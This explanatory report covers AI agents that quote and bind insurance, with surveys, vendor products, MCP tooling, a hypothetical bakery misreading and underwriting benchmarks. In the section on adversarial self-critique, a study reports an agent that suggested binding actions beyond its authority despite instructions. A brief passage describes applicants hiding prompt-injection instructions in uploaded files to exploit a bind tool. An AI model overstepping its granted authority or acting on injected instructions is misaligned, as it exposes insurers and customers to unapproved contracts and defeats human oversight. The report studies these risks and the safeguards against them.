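# AI agents that bind insurance coverage without a human decision, and the rules on oversight and accountability

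## What binding insurance means and where people used to decide

An insurance policy is a contract in which an insurer takes a premium and promises to pay if a described loss happens. Binding insurance means committing the insurer to that promise, from a stated moment and on stated terms. For a long time a person did this, either an employee of the insurer or an outside agent with the insurer's permission. Software now does a good deal of it, and since about 2025 insurers and their suppliers have been trying out AI agents, meaning software that pursues a goal over several steps and acts through tools without human input at each step. With the right permissions, an AI agent can take an application, price it, commit the insurer and collect the premium without anyone reviewing the file. Much insurance law assumes that a licensed or named person is involved. Regulators can question that person,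 limit what they do or take away their licence, but it isn't obvious how they would do the equivalent with a program.

### From application to policy

A sale starts with an application, which sets out facts about the customer and about the car, building, business or life they want to insure. The quote is a price based on those facts, and it holds if they are right. Underwriting is the decision whether to accept the risk, at what price and on what terms. Quoting and underwriting often overlap. A car insurance quote usually includes most of the underwriting, while the first price for a factory or a large life policy may change once the inspection or the medical records come back. Binding, payment and the issue of the policy document follow. The timing of payment varies, since some insurers make the first premium a condition of cover and others send a bill later.

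Binding is the step that matters legally. Suppose a shop owner gets a quote on Tuesday, an agent binds the cover at noon on Wednesday with the premium to follow, and the shop burns down that night. The owner has no policy document and has paid nothing, and the insurer still owes the claim. Had the fire come on Tuesday night, the insurer would owe nothing, because a quote alone covers no losses. (In the US, the temporary contract that fills the gap before the policy arrives is called a binder.)

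Once an insurer binds coverage, it has limited ways to end it. It can cancel the policy for the future, usually with notice, or attempt rescission, which means cancelling the policy as if it had never existed, usually because the application contained a false statement that mattered. Both are harder than refusing coverage in the first place. An insurer can correct a mistake in a quote and perhaps annoy the customer, but after binding, the same mistake can leave it paying for a destroyed building.

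### Who decided what

The insurer carries the risk and pays the claims. Its staff write the underwriting guidelines, the rules on which risks the company may accept, on what terms and up to what limits. Its actuaries work out the rates, and its underwriters handle the cases the guidelines leave open.

Some insurers delegate part of their underwriting and binding to a managing general agent (MGA), an outside firm that acts for them under a written contract, usually because the MGA knows a niche that the insurer doesn't. The contract matters so much because the MGA's staff choose the risks and the insurer pays if they choose badly.

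In US law, a "producer" is a person or firm licensed to sell, solicit or negotiate insurance. Producers include agents, who mostly act for insurers, and brokers, who mostly act for customers. They decide which insurers to approach and what cover to recommend. Many agents also hold binding authority, an insurer's permission to commit the insurer to risks within stated limits. A local agent might bind cover on an ordinary house over the phone but have to refer an application for a house on a flood plain to the insurer.

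Regulators have generally overseen the firms and people who decide which customers to insure, acting before or after the sale rather than taking part in the decision. They license insurers and producers, monitor whether insurers can pay their claims, and in many lines of business review prices and policy wording. The United States leaves most of this to the states, whose regulators write model laws and common examination tools through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). In the European Union and the United Kingdom, national authorities regulate insurance.

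### The policies that no underwriter saw

Even before AI, insurers sold many of the policies that households buy without a person deciding on each application. For years they have sold standard car, home and travel cover by straight-through processing, which means a computer handles the application from start to finish.

A driver fills in a web form. The software compares the answers with records of past accidents and claims and applies eligibility rules, such as no more than two accidents in three years and no car above a certain value. If the application passes, a rating engine calculates the premium from fixed rules and, where the law requires, from rates filed with the regulator. The driver pays by card and the cover starts at midnight. If the application fails a rule, the software refuses it or sends it to a human underwriter. Travel insurance can be even simpler to buy, with the customer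 ticking a box while buying a plane ticket and answering few questions beyond the traveller's age and the length of the trip.

People made the decisions here in advance, for whole classes of applicants rather than for each driver. A manager approved the rule about accidents, and an actuary worked out the rates. The same answers always produce the same result, so an examiner who wants to know why a particular driver got a policy can read the rule and find the manager who approved it and can answer for the result.

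### Support, augmentation and automation

US regulators use three terms to describe how much of a decision a machine makes. In "support", the system provides information but doesn't suggest a decision. In "augmentation", it suggests an answer and a human decides. In "automation", no human intervenes. The NAIC's surveys of insurers use these terms, as does the draft AI Risk Evaluation Supplement, a questionnaire for examining insurers' AI included in the meeting papers of the NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026).

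Home insurance claims provide examples of the milder two, support and augmentation. Kevin Gaffney, then Vermont's insurance commissioner and chair of the NAIC's survey work, reported in *2022-23 Home Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Analysis* (2023) that over 60% of the models that estimate losses from photographs of damage only support the person handling the claim. Over 60% of the models for claims triage, which sorts new claims by how much attention they need, augment the work, meaning the software proposes and an employee decides. The same is true of over 60% of the models for recovering money from whoever caused a loss. A life insurer's model that approves an application by itself is an example of automation.

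The draft Supplement treats both automation and augmentation as having "direct consumer impact" if the output can shape a final outcome such as eligibility or premium. That seems right, because a recommendation that a busy employee nearly always accepts has much the same effect on the customer as a decision.

### How many insurers had automated underwriting

Between 2021 and 2025 the NAIC surveyed four lines of insurance. States ran the surveys under their examination powers and mostly picked larger companies. The NAIC's *Data Call* (2021) for car insurance required answers from insurers that operated in any of nine states and had at least $75 million in national car premium. *Artificial Intelligence and Insurance Regulation* (Cole, Fier and Marzen, 2026) compares all four surveys and gives the number of car insurers that took part. *US NAIC Fall 2022 National Meeting Highlights* (2022),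 a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown, also gives the dates of the earlier rounds.

| Line | Answers due or collected | Insurers responding | Using, planning or exploring AI | Underwriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | October 2021 | 193 | 88% | 34 insurers had AI underwriting models in use |
| Home | December 2022 | 194 | 70% | 91 insurers had AI underwriting models in use; about half of the models were automated |
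| Life | June 2023 | 161 | 58% | 29 insurers had automated approval or denial in use |
| Health | November 2024 to January 2025 | 93 | 92% | Not among the ten areas surveyed |

*2023 Life Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Gaffney, 2023) found that 29 life insurers, 18% of those that responded, used models for automated approval or denial decisions. Across all uses in pricing and underwriting, 48% of life insurers' models ran without human involvement.

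Even the figure of 29 companies needs to be read with care, because an employee still made the decision in some of the cases that insurers listed under automated approval and denial. *Life Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*, the detailed report by DeFrain, Andrews and colleagues on the NAIC's staff, shows how insurers classified each model they had listed there. Of 54 classifications, 29 were automation (the match with the number of companies is a coincidence), 11 were augmentation, 4 were support and 10 were "other".

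That count also combines approvals with denials, and an automated denial may be unfair but doesn't commit the insurer to coverage. The home survey has the same problem. Gaffney found that most home insurers with underwriting models used them for denials, either automated or as an input to a human decision, or for checking policy details. We can therefore infer little from "about half automated" about how many home policies a model had bound.

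In another respect, the surveys undercount automated decisions. DeFrain and colleagues explain that the life survey left out scorecards that map an applicant's characteristics to a decision by fixed rules. Much straight-through processing works this way, so an insurer could have been issuing policies by computer for years and truthfully reported no AI. The percentages are also hard to compare across lines of insurance, because the life and health surveys counted generalized linear models, a standard statistical method for setting insurance prices, and the car and home surveys did not.

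Health insurance adds little on this point. Federal law already stops US insurers from turning down applicants for individual major medical cover because of their health, so there is less underwriting to automate. Sources also disagree on how many health insurers were using, planning or exploring AI. Humphreys (2025), in *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis*, reports 86 of 93 (92%), while Cole and colleagues report 78 (84%). The NAIC collected those answers up to January 2025, when the first pilots of AI agents in insurance were starting. The underwriting figures for other lines of insurance are older.

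In the life survey, 39 insurers said they track contracts issued using AI separately from those that went through full underwriting, and 55 said they don't. DeFrain and colleagues think that many of the 55 probably keep track by other means. Any that don't would have trouble identifying which of their policies a machine had approved.

### What AI agents add

Support, augmentation and automation describe how much a person does. AI can also be classified by what the machine does. According to the NAIC minutes, Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, which rates insurers' financial strength, described three types to state regulators in August 2026. Predictive AI uses data to score, rank, classify or flag something, as a pricing model does. Generative AI creates content, such as a summary of a medical file, and can sound confident when it is wrong. Agentic AI works through a series of steps toward a goal,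 and can look things up, update a system or move work along.

According to Imsirovic, overseers ask different questions about each kind of AI. With a predictive model, they ask whether the company tested it, whether it is fair and whether its performance is slipping. With a generative model, they ask whether anyone can trust the output. An agentic system may raise all of those questions, along with new ones about what it can access, what gets recorded, where a person steps in, and whether anyone can stop or reverse an action.

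The two divisions are independent of each other. A predictive model that approves life insurance applications by itself is fully automated, though it does only one thing. An AI agent that gathers a whole underwriting file and then waits for an underwriter's signature is augmentation, however capable it is. These labels also don't show how much is at stake. Imsirovic's example of a modest use was an agent that processes narrowly defined changes to existing policies. The most demanding cases were agents that pay claims or make underwriting decisions.

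An AI agent can handle applications that the car insurance website couldn't. For example, a broker might email an application for a restaurant, with a lease, photographs of the kitchen and five years of claims history attached. The website has no field for any of this, so in the past the email went to an underwriter. An AI agent can read it, work out that the certificate for the fire suppression system has expired, ask the broker for a new one, check the reply, run the rating engine and enter the cover in the insurer's policy system.

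The old website also created policies and charged cards, but only after following steps that people had set in advance. The agent has the same power to change outside records, but it interprets material that comes in no fixed form and chooses its next step. If the restaurant should never have been covered, an examiner may find the agent's instructions, its permissions and a log of what it did, but no rule that anyone wrote for that case.

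Tools that let AI agents change external systems are spreading quickly outside insurance. Imsirovic cited work by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, with the Bank of England on more than 177,000 tools built for AI agents. Over 16 months, tools that make such changes rose from about a quarter of usage to 65%. The number of servers able to execute payments rose from about 46 to more than 1,200 in a year.

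Products that can bind cover exist, but sources differ on how far insurers have adopted agentic AI. Lawson, Wang and Hopkins, in *Tracking the Evolution of AI Insurance Regulation*, date the first pilots to early 2025 and say that by the middle of that year trade publications and consultants had documented real use in claims, fraud detection and underwriting. More than a year later, in the NAIC minutes, Imsirovic described agentic AI as mostly in early pilots and mostly in low-stakes jobs such as answering common questions. Insurers typically tell him that they don't use AI for underwriting, or that they monitor it if they do. Most consistently, they tell him that there is a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve each decision before it takes effect, but he hears this mostly in conversation and has seen little documentation. Trade publications and consultants have some reason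 to overstate adoption, and insurers speaking to a rating agency have some reason to understate it, so the true level is probably somewhere in between.

At the same meeting, Mary Block, a Vermont regulator, compared overseeing an AI agent to supervising a nonhuman employee and said insurers should plan for its failure as they plan for losing a key employee. The comparison works for the insurer's own planning but less well for a regulator, who can summon a human employee to explain a decision or bar them from the business.

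Still, the car insurance website had no person deciding on each policy, and regulators accepted that because people at the insurer were accountable for its rules. Some of the law on binding may require no more than this, but other parts may require a person to make the decision. The question for each legal rule, from the application to the claim, is which of these it requires.

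## How an AI agent gets from an application to a bound policy

The decisions an AI agent makes during a sale depend on how its builders connected it to the insurer's other software. In some products, it only talks to the customer and passes the answers to an older system, which sets the price and creates the policy. In others, it could read the documents and judge the risk itself. Both kinds of sale can finish without a person and follow much the same steps.

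### One sale, step by step

Suppose a tenant opens a chat window and asks for $30,000 of coverage for the contents of a rented apartment. The sale might go like this.

1. The AI agent collects the facts. It asks about the address, the start date, past claims and so on, in whatever order the conversation takes, and puts each answer into a field that the insurer's software can read. It may also take facts from documents or from an account the customer already has.
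2. It sends those fields to an eligibility check, which applies the insurer's rules and returns a yes, a no or an instruction to refer the case to an underwriter.
3. It calls the rating engine, which returns a premium, usually with a quote number and an expiry date.
4. It shows the disclosures that the law and the insurer require. These might include the limits, the exclusions and the deductible, which is the part of each loss the customer pays.
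5. It asks for consent. The customer has to agree to this cover at this price, so the software should store what was on the screen as well as the click.
6. It starts the payment. A payment company normally takes the card details on its own form and sends back a confirmation, so the AI agent never handles the card number.
7. It sends the bind instruction, with the quote number, the start date and the proof of payment. The insurer's policy system creates the policy and returns a policy number.
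8. The software writes the record of the answers, the quote, the disclosures, the consent, the payment and the policy. The insurer also needs a log of what the AI agent read and did, because otherwise nobody can tell later where a wrong answer came from.

A sale can also go wrong between two steps. If the card payment goes through but the bind instruction times out, the customer has paid and has no policy. If the AI agent tries again, the customer may end up with two policies. Online shops have long prevented duplicate purchases by giving each purchase a unique number, so that a repeated request has no further effect. An AI agent can also tell the customer "you're covered" when it hasn't received a policy number, and the customer may rely on that before anyone notices the mistake.

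The disclosure step has already caused a public dispute. In September 2026 the online insurance marketplace Insurify blocked Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, which people can send to shop for them. Insurify complained that Muse showed customers the price but left out limits, deductibles, discounts, eligibility and disclosures (Hemenway, 2026, *Online Insurance Marketplace Insurify Blocks Meta's Personal AI Agent Muse*). Insurify's motives may be mixed, since it would prefer people to shop on its own pages, but a seller can send full disclosures to another company's AI agent and still not know whether the customer saw them.

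### The Model Context Protocol

A language model by itself only produces text. To get a price or create a policy, it has to connect to the insurer's systems, which differ from one insurer to the next. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released as an open standard in November 2024, is a common format for these connections. The UK AI Security Institute's *How are AI Agents used?* compares it to a universal plug.

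*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a paper on finding AI agents that employees run without approval, describes the two ends of the connection as a host and servers. The host is the AI agent's own program, such as ChatGPT or an insurer's chat window. The servers are programs that offer it tools (functions it can call).

An insurer's server might offer separate tools for looking up policy wording, quoting, taking payment and binding cover. The host fetches a list that gives each tool's name, a plain-language description and the inputs it requires. When the tenant asks what the cover would cost, the model picks the quote tool and writes a request with the inputs filled in. The host sends the request, the server runs the insurer's code and returns a premium, and the model reports it to the tenant. *Seismology modeling agent* (2025), which applies the same protocol to geophysics, describes the same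 division of work, in which the model decides when to use a tool and the software around it makes the call.

Since the model chooses when to call each tool, it can call them in the wrong order or skip one. To prevent this, an insurer can write "always show the disclosures before binding" in the AI agent's instructions, which the agent will usually follow. Or it can build the bind tool to reject any request without a valid quote number and proof of consent, so that a skipped step produces an error message and no policy. The bind tool is the better place for a rule about a step that the law requires.

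Connecting a system through MCP doesn't determine how much the AI agent may do alone. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), the research paper behind the institute's summary, distinguishes the actions an agent can take, which depend on its tools, from its autonomy, which depends on how people configure it. The same bind tool could run immediately or wait for someone's approval. On the customer's side, Muse can only suggest an action, and a separate system called Sentinel allows it, blocks it or sends it to the user for approval, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026).

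Stein also cites a survey in which 68% of those deploying AI agents typically let them take no more than ten steps before a person intervenes. The tenant's whole purchase took eight, so it could have finished within that limit, though the survey may have counted steps differently. Limiting the number of steps is a poor safeguard when a single step can commit an insurer to $30,000.

The MCP specification, as quoted in *Detecting Shadow AI*, warns that tools "represent arbitrary code execution and must be treated with appropriate caution". Whoever connects a tool is letting a language model run a program. With a tool that looks up policy wording, the worst result is probably a bad answer, but a bind tool can commit the insurer to a contract.

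### A fixed engine or an AI judgment

Buddy has run insurance sales through its software since 2018. Insurers and distributors load a product into its ION Engine, which turns the policy into structured data. An AI agent connected through MCP can then ask about the product, get a quote, bind coverage and take payment. The engine, not the language model, calculates the premium and applies the eligibility rules, using the same fixed process as for sales through ordinary websites.

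Buddy's product page, *Sell Insurance Through Conversation*, explains the division of work in more detail. The language model interprets what the customer types, collects the answers and responds to questions about the policy. The engine checks each field, enforces the disclosures, calculates the price, runs the checkout and issues the policy. It also asks for confirmation in two stages before taking any money. Buddy describes the engine as deterministic, unlike the conversation.

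This is similar to older car insurance websites, with a chat in place of the form. An examiner can still read the rule that qualified a customer for coverage, which is a large advantage over relying on a language model's explanation of its decision.

Buddy goes further and promises that its customers can't sell an invalid policy. That is true only if "valid" means the application passed the rules. The engine can check that a field contains a date, but not that the date is correct. Suppose the insurer asks whether anyone else lives in the apartment, and the tenant says that a brother stays for a few months each winter. The model has to turn that into a yes or a no. If it picks the wrong one, every later step will use the wrong answer without producing an error.

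Pre-filled answers have a similar weakness. Buddy lets a seller pass in details it already holds so that the customer can skip questions. In its sample chat, the customer's date of birth and address are already on file. A customer may therefore buy a policy based on an old address without being asked whether it is still correct.

The model also answers questions about coverage. In another of Buddy's examples, a customer asks whether the policy covers a laptop stolen from a car, and the software finds the relevant section and answers yes, subject to a $500 deductible. Answers based on retrieved policy text should be more reliable than answers from the model's memory. But if the software finds the clause that grants coverage and misses an exclusion elsewhere in the policy, the customer buys a correctly issued policy that doesn't provide the coverage the software described.

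In the alternative design, the AI agent reads the text of the underwriting guidelines and whatever the applicant has sent, then decides whether the insurer should take the risk. It has to work out what the documents mean, which guideline applies, whether a gap in the information matters and when to ask an underwriter for help. The price may still come from a rating engine, particularly where the insurer has to use filed rates.

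Insurers have a reason to want this, because much business insurance doesn't fit a standard form. In the Casualty Actuarial Society's *Stock Shock*, Farah Ismail of the consultancy WTW expects AI to affect home and car insurance more than commercial and specialty risks, which involve more underwriter judgment and negotiated terms. An AI agent might supply the judgment that a fixed engine can't, but its accuracy would need to be tested.

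An agent with this much discretion can fail in more ways. It can misread a document, or read it correctly and apply the wrong guideline. It can accept one application and later refuse an identical one, especially if the supplier has updated the model in between. An applicant could also hide instructions to the agent in an uploaded file, which is known as prompt injection. Stein points out that an agent can act on malicious instructions only if it has the tools to do so, and an agent that can bind insurance has a tool that a dishonest applicant would want to exploit.

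An AI agent's mistakes are also harder to correct than a fixed engine's. An engine with a bad rule will accept every similar risk until an employee finds the rule and changes it. The agent's bad judgment may not come from a single rule that someone could change.

Much real underwriting probably falls between the two. According to the NAIC minutes, Imsirovic of AM Best told regulators that insurers who use AI in underwriting mostly use it to turn unstructured material into structured data. If fixed rules then act on that data, they apply reliably but may be applied to incorrect facts.

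### Who allows quoting and who allows binding

So far, insurers and marketplaces have let AI agents get quotes more readily than bind coverage. In February 2026, Insurify, a digital agent licensed in all 50 states, launched an app inside ChatGPT that gave price estimates in the chat and sent people to Insurify to buy the policy (Insurance Journal, *Insurify Starts App With ChatGPT to Allow Consumers to Shop for Insurance*, 2026). A later version provides live, personalised car insurance quotes in 11 states. The customer then buys the policy on the insurer's website or through Insurify's own agency, depending on the insurer.

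Insurify reported that traffic from ChatGPT grew 151% in the six months after the launch and revenue from those visitors grew 212%, but it gave no totals. It also said that 5.7% of new customers in the first half of 2026 had discovered it through AI conversations, up from 0.15% a year earlier, which suggests that the channel is still small but growing fast.

The Zebra, a rival marketplace, lists an integration with Muse among its 2026 announcements in *Welcome to the Newsroom*. By early December, both marketplaces let customers' personal AI agents compare quotes and shop, according to PYMNTS's *Insurers Let AI Agents Shop for Coverage on Their Own Terms* (2026). Buying from The Zebra can still involve a handover. For policies from the insurer Root, customers move to Root's own site to buy, or The Zebra's human agents finish the application and bind the policy on Root's platform, according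 to Coverager's *Root integrates with The Zebra*.

The home insurer Kin has adopted WebMCP, a related method that lets a web page offer its functions to an AI agent as tools. *Kin Insurance opens its quoting to ChatGPT agents* (Recamara, 2026) reports that ChatGPT can now get a Kin quote for a homeowner.

A few companies let AI agents bind policies. Buddy, an insurance technology company, offers this in early access to insurers, MGAs and distributors. Some of them keep a human agent in the sale and use the AI only to lead the customer to a checkout page. Another insurance technology company, Sure, announced in 2025 that AI agents could quote, bind and service policies through its MCP connection without human intervention. According to FF News' *Sure Launches Insurance Industry's First Model Context Protocol (MCP) Capability*, the agents make binding decisions "within predetermined parameters".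 An examiner would need to know whether that phrase describes an engine that applies fixed rules or an AI agent that uses its own judgment up to a limit.

Sure also said that its test partners had cut the time from quote to bind by 95% and customer service response times by 80%. It gave no baseline or number of policies, and the figures don't show whether the policies were bound correctly.

Plymouth Rock, a home and car insurer, may have gone furthest with ordinary customers. Recamara (2026), in *Plymouth Rock's ChatGPT quoting plugin puts the agent channel on notice*, reports that homeowners can bind a personalised quote without speaking to a producer. That doesn't establish that an AI agent binds the policy, since a homeowner could also bypass the producer by getting a quote in a chat and clicking "buy" on a web page.

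ACORD Solutions Group, the software company of the insurance data-standards body ACORD, connected its products to MCP in May 2026. Its *Insurance Industry Is Now Agentic AI-Ready with MCP Architecture* (2026) lists binding among the tasks that AI agents can carry out through those products. But in its example of an agent placing a risk between a broker and an insurer, the agent moves the data and an underwriter still has to authorise the bind. The marketplace Policygenius similarly tells users in its *AI Disclaimer* that automated tools may assist with underwriting and eligibility, but that material insurance decisions remain subject to applicable human review.

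On November 5, 2026, Lemonade (2026) described its support for personal AI agents as "coming soon". Allstate expects to launch a personal assistant in early 2027 that will also work with other assistants such as Muse. Its chief executive, Tom Wilson, said the company was still testing the algorithms, according to *Allstate's AI Ecosystem to Include a Personal Agentic Assistant for Customers* (Hemenway, 2026). Wilson spoke of customers who would like a machine to handle their transactions, which could include binding coverage or mean something much more modest.

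| Company | Quoting through an AI agent | Binding through an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Buddy | Early access | Early access |
| Sure | Yes | Yes, within set parameters |
| Plymouth Rock | Yes, in ChatGPT | Possible without a producer; the AI agent's part is unclear |
| ACORD Solutions Group | Yes | An underwriter authorises it |
| Insurify | Yes | Customer buys from the insurer or Insurify's agency |
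| The Zebra | Yes | For Root policies, customer buys on Root's site or through a human agent |
| Kin | Yes, in ChatGPT | None reported |
| Lemonade | Announced | Unclear |
| Allstate | Announced for early 2027 | Unclear |

None of these companies clearly describes an AI agent that judges a risk and then binds it with no underwriter involved, although Sure's wording could be read that way. This fits with Imsirovic's remark in August, recorded by the NAIC, that agentic AI in insurance was mostly in early pilots. Kin's launch came later, but it concerns quotes. An insurer could be running such an agent privately and would have little reason to advertise it.

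### Tools that act and tools that pay

The UK AI Security Institute's study of agent tools, which Imsirovic cited to regulators, covers far more than insurance. Stein collected 177,436 tools for the study from public MCP servers created between November 2024 and February 2026. A language model sorted them into tools that read data, tools that analyse it and "action" tools that change something outside the AI agent, such as a file or an account. Human experts checked samples and agreed with its classification of 81% of the tools they checked.

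The paper uses downloads to measure the rise in action tools from 27% to 65%. Its count of servers that can make payments rises from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, and runs a month later than Imsirovic's.

Payment servers seem to have grown in line with the whole field. Their number grew about 34-fold, while the total number of public tools grew about 36-fold over the same period. The comparison is rough because one count is of servers and the other is of tools. Many of the payment tools also move cryptocurrency, which few people use to buy home insurance.

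Downloads are also an imperfect measure of use because they count installations, and Stein had to assume that each installation meant one use of every tool on the server. Software development accounts for 90% of downloads. The figures leave out servers that companies host remotely and connectors that chatbot makers have already approved, and an insurer would probably offer a bind tool in one of those ways. So the study is good evidence that software for acting and paying is now widely available, but it is weak evidence of how many insurers use it.

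It also found that general-purpose tools, such as those that operate a web browser, drove much of the growth in action tools. An AI agent with a browser can fill in and submit a form that an insurer built for people, including the card details. Deloitte's *Rethinking insurance distribution* also notes that AI agents can already use insurers' websites, whether or not the insurers have arranged for it. An insurer that has never offered a bind tool may therefore be selling policies to AI agents without knowing it.

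### A bakery that the insurer should have refused

Small businesses are a plausible next market for AI shopping agents. *AI shopping agents are coming for personal lines. Is small commercial next?* (Snape, 2026) reports an analyst's view that the simplest small commercial accounts could be vulnerable to these agents, although business owners have been surprisingly reluctant to give up human advice.

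The owner of an American bakery wants a business policy that covers the building, the equipment and claims by customers. On an insurer's website, the owner can chat with the insurer's own AI agent. The insurer has given the agent its underwriting guidelines, access to the rating engine and permission to bind small-business policies of up to $1 million without human approval. One guideline excludes any building with a certain make of electrical panel, which the manufacturer recalled because it can overheat, unless an electrician has replaced the panel.

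In July, the owner answers every question truthfully and uploads a nine-page inspection report from March. Page six has the line "Panel: recalled model. Replacement scheduled for May." The AI agent assumes that an electrician replaced the panel in May and doesn't ask the owner, who had put the job off to save money.

The agent notes "panel replaced, May", concludes that the bakery meets the guidelines and gets a premium of $4,200 from the rating engine. The consent screen lists the cover, the price and the exclusions, but not the facts the agent took from the report, so the owner has no chance to correct them. The owner agrees and pays, and at 4:10 p.m. the agent binds $800,000 of cover on the building and equipment, to start at midnight.

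Nothing flags the error, because every other part of the system has worked. The rating engine gave the right price for the building as the agent described it. A fixed eligibility rule wouldn't have stopped the sale either, if the answer to "has the panel been replaced?" had come from the same misreading. A human underwriter might have called to check, or might have skimmed page six and made the same mistake.

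Five weeks later, a fire starts in the panel and causes $300,000 in damage. The adjuster who handles the claim is the first person at the insurer to read the inspection report.

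## How well AI agents underwrite in tests

An AI agent that binds policies by itself has to notice when a file lacks a fact it needs, which the bakery's agent failed to do. Most of the public evidence on how often agents miss such gaps comes from experiments on invented or specially prepared applications.

### 635 invented businesses

In *Agentic AI and Retrieval-Augmented Models in Straight-Through Underwriting*, Richardson, Meyers and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could decide small-business applications without an underwriter. They used a language model to write a 143-page underwriting guidebook for 127 types of business, with 16 rules that apply to every applicant and six more for each type. They then created five applications per type, 635 in all. Human reviewers checked that each application matched its correct decision and the reason for it.

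Each type of business had five applications. One met every rule, another clearly broke one, and a third required the system to infer whether it complied. For example, a market leases 12,000 square feet and sells groceries in the front half, so the system has to calculate that the grocery area is 6,000 square feet and compare that with a limit of 5,000. The last two applications each left out a decisive fact. The system could find one of these facts in simulated outside records, but the other wasn't available anywhere, so the right answer was to refer the case to a person.

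Three systems had to accept, reject or refer each application and give a reason. The simplest was a single language model with a fixed extract from the guidebook. A retrieval system first searched the guidebook for relevant passages. The agentic system divided the work among three AI agents, which sorted the applications, looked for missing facts (including in the outside records) and checked rules that took several steps. These are the shares of correct decisions when all three systems ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.2:

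| Application | Single model | Retrieval | Agentic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meets every rule | 96.9% | 95.3% | 100% |
| Openly breaks a rule | 84.3% | 83.5% | 81.9% |
| Takes several steps | 70.1% | 66.1% | 78.0% |
| Missing fact is in outside records | 80.3% | 85.8% | 88.2% |
| Missing fact is nowhere | 56.7% | 53.5% | 84.3% |
| All 635 | 77.6% | 76.9% | 86.5% |

A system that rejected everybody would have scored 54.3%. The agentic system's design mattered more than the model it ran on. It still got 85.1% right with GPT-4o mini, a smaller and cheaper model, well above GPT-5.2's score without the agentic system.

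The agentic system improved most over the single model in cases like the bakery's, where the file didn't contain enough information to decide. The single model made a decision anyway in 55 of those 127 cases, and the agentic system did so in 20. Searching the guidebook didn't help, because a system can find the right rule and still fail to detect that the fact the rule depends on is missing.

The agentic system also got 23 of the 127 open violations wrong. A fixed eligibility rule would catch all of these if the disqualifying fact were in a field it could read, which is a good reason to keep such rules even when an AI agent reads the documents.

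Richardson and colleagues don't separately report how many bad risks the system accepted, which is the figure an insurer would most want. The agentic system accepted all 127 applications that met every rule, and only those deserved acceptance, so its 86 mistakes were all on applications it should have rejected or referred. Some of those mistakes would have been fairly harmless, such as referring an application to an underwriter when it should have been rejected. Others may have been acceptances, which would have bound the insurer to a bad risk.

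The totals also show a weakness in the test. No application with a complication was acceptable, so a system could score well by not accepting any application that had one. That may be why the single model, which couldn't look anything up, still got 80.3% right when the decisive fact was in the outside records. The test doesn't measure whether a system can recognise odd-looking businesses that are good risks, which real underwriters also have to do.

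The agentic system's explanations were somewhat closer in meaning to the correct reasons than the single model's, with an average similarity of 0.779 against 0.709, where 1 would be a perfect match. The agentic system took 4.7 seconds per application, compared with 1.6 for the single model, but the extra time is worthwhile if it prevents even a few bad policies.

### A critic that checks the draft

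Another way to catch mistakes is to have AI criticise its own reasoning. Roy and Singh (2026), in *Agentic AI for Commercial Insurance Underwriting with Adversarial Self-Critique*, tried this on 500 commercial insurance cases from a dataset by Snorkel AI, a company that builds data and tests for AI systems. They used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 as both the underwriting agent and the critic. The agent read the file and the insurer's guidelines and drafted a recommendation. The critic checked every stated fact against the file, looked for breaches of the guidelines and considered at least one hypothetical problem. The agent then revised its draft once, and a human underwriter made the decision.

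The critic raised the accuracy of the recommendations from 92% to 96%. The share of recommendations with invented statements, such as a monitored alarm that was not in the file, fell from 11.3% to 3.8%. With the critic, the agent would have bound five risks that it should have turned down, instead of 18. The benefit was greatest in complex cases, where accuracy rose from 85% to 93%. The critic added about five minutes and 26 cents to each case.

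In one case, a restaurant stated on its application that it served no alcohol, but the attached menu listed a full bar. Working alone, the agent recommended cover at the standard rate, but the critic noticed the contradiction. In a separate set of 30 files with deliberate contradictions, the agent flagged 13 on its own, and the agent and critic together flagged 27.

Some of the paper's numbers are inconsistent. For example, 11.3% of 500 cases would be 56.5 cases, and human underwriters are 100% accurate by definition in one place but 98% accurate on complex cases in another. The direction of the results is probably more reliable than the exact figures. A critic that runs on the same model as the agent it checks may miss the same things. In one case, neither fully recognised that a daycare on the premises triggered a special underwriting rule.

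Roy and Singh deliberately prevented the system from binding coverage. Its tools could only read data, its output form had no field for binding, and it recorded a decision only after an underwriter had approved it. They argue against full automation where regulation calls for human oversight, and say that one badly chosen risk can cost far more than the extra checking.

The tests also show why an insurer shouldn't rely on instructions alone. The agent had been told not to issue binding decisions, but without the critic it suggested actions beyond its authority in seven of 25 tests of its limits. With the critic, it did so in none. The seven suggestions were harmless only because the agent had no tool to carry them out.

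The 96% therefore describes drafts that an underwriter would still review, and it doesn't measure how well people catch the remaining errors. If an insurer removed the underwriter and carried out every recommendation, it would insure the five bad risks in 500. At that 1% rate, an insurer that processed 20,000 similar applications would bind about 200 policies that it shouldn't have.

### An easy benchmark and a hard one

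Researchers at Snorkel built a benchmark of 300 underwriting tasks at a fictional insurer and used it to compare 13 models (Dsouza, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2026, *Benchmarking Agents in Insurance Underwriting Environments*). The tasks included classifying a business, checking whether the insurer wanted the risk and choosing a deductible. Another model played an underwriter who revealed at most two facts at a time, so the AI agent had to ask good questions. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, got about 90% of the tasks right, and the worst got 30%.

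The models did worse when the insurer's rules differed from what might be expected. Claude Haiku 4.5 was nearly perfect on the tasks with the least surprising answers and 66% accurate on those with the most surprising ones. In 58% to 66% of product recommendation cases, two small OpenAI models named products that the insurer didn't sell. Such errors are a serious weakness for underwriting, since an insurer's guidelines matter most where they depart from common practice.

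Dsouza and colleagues also repeated the tasks up to four times and counted a task as passed only if the model was right every time. Correctness fell by roughly 20% because the models were sometimes right on one run and wrong on another, which an average score can hide.

Newer models do well on this test. The top score on Snorkel AI's *SnorkelUnderwrite* leaderboard is 91%, by GPT-5.4, and the company has archived the benchmark. On its successor, SnorkelUnderwrite 2.0, the top three scores are 30.5% by Grok 4.7, 30.4% by GLM 5.3 and 30.0% by Nemotron 3 Ultra 550B.

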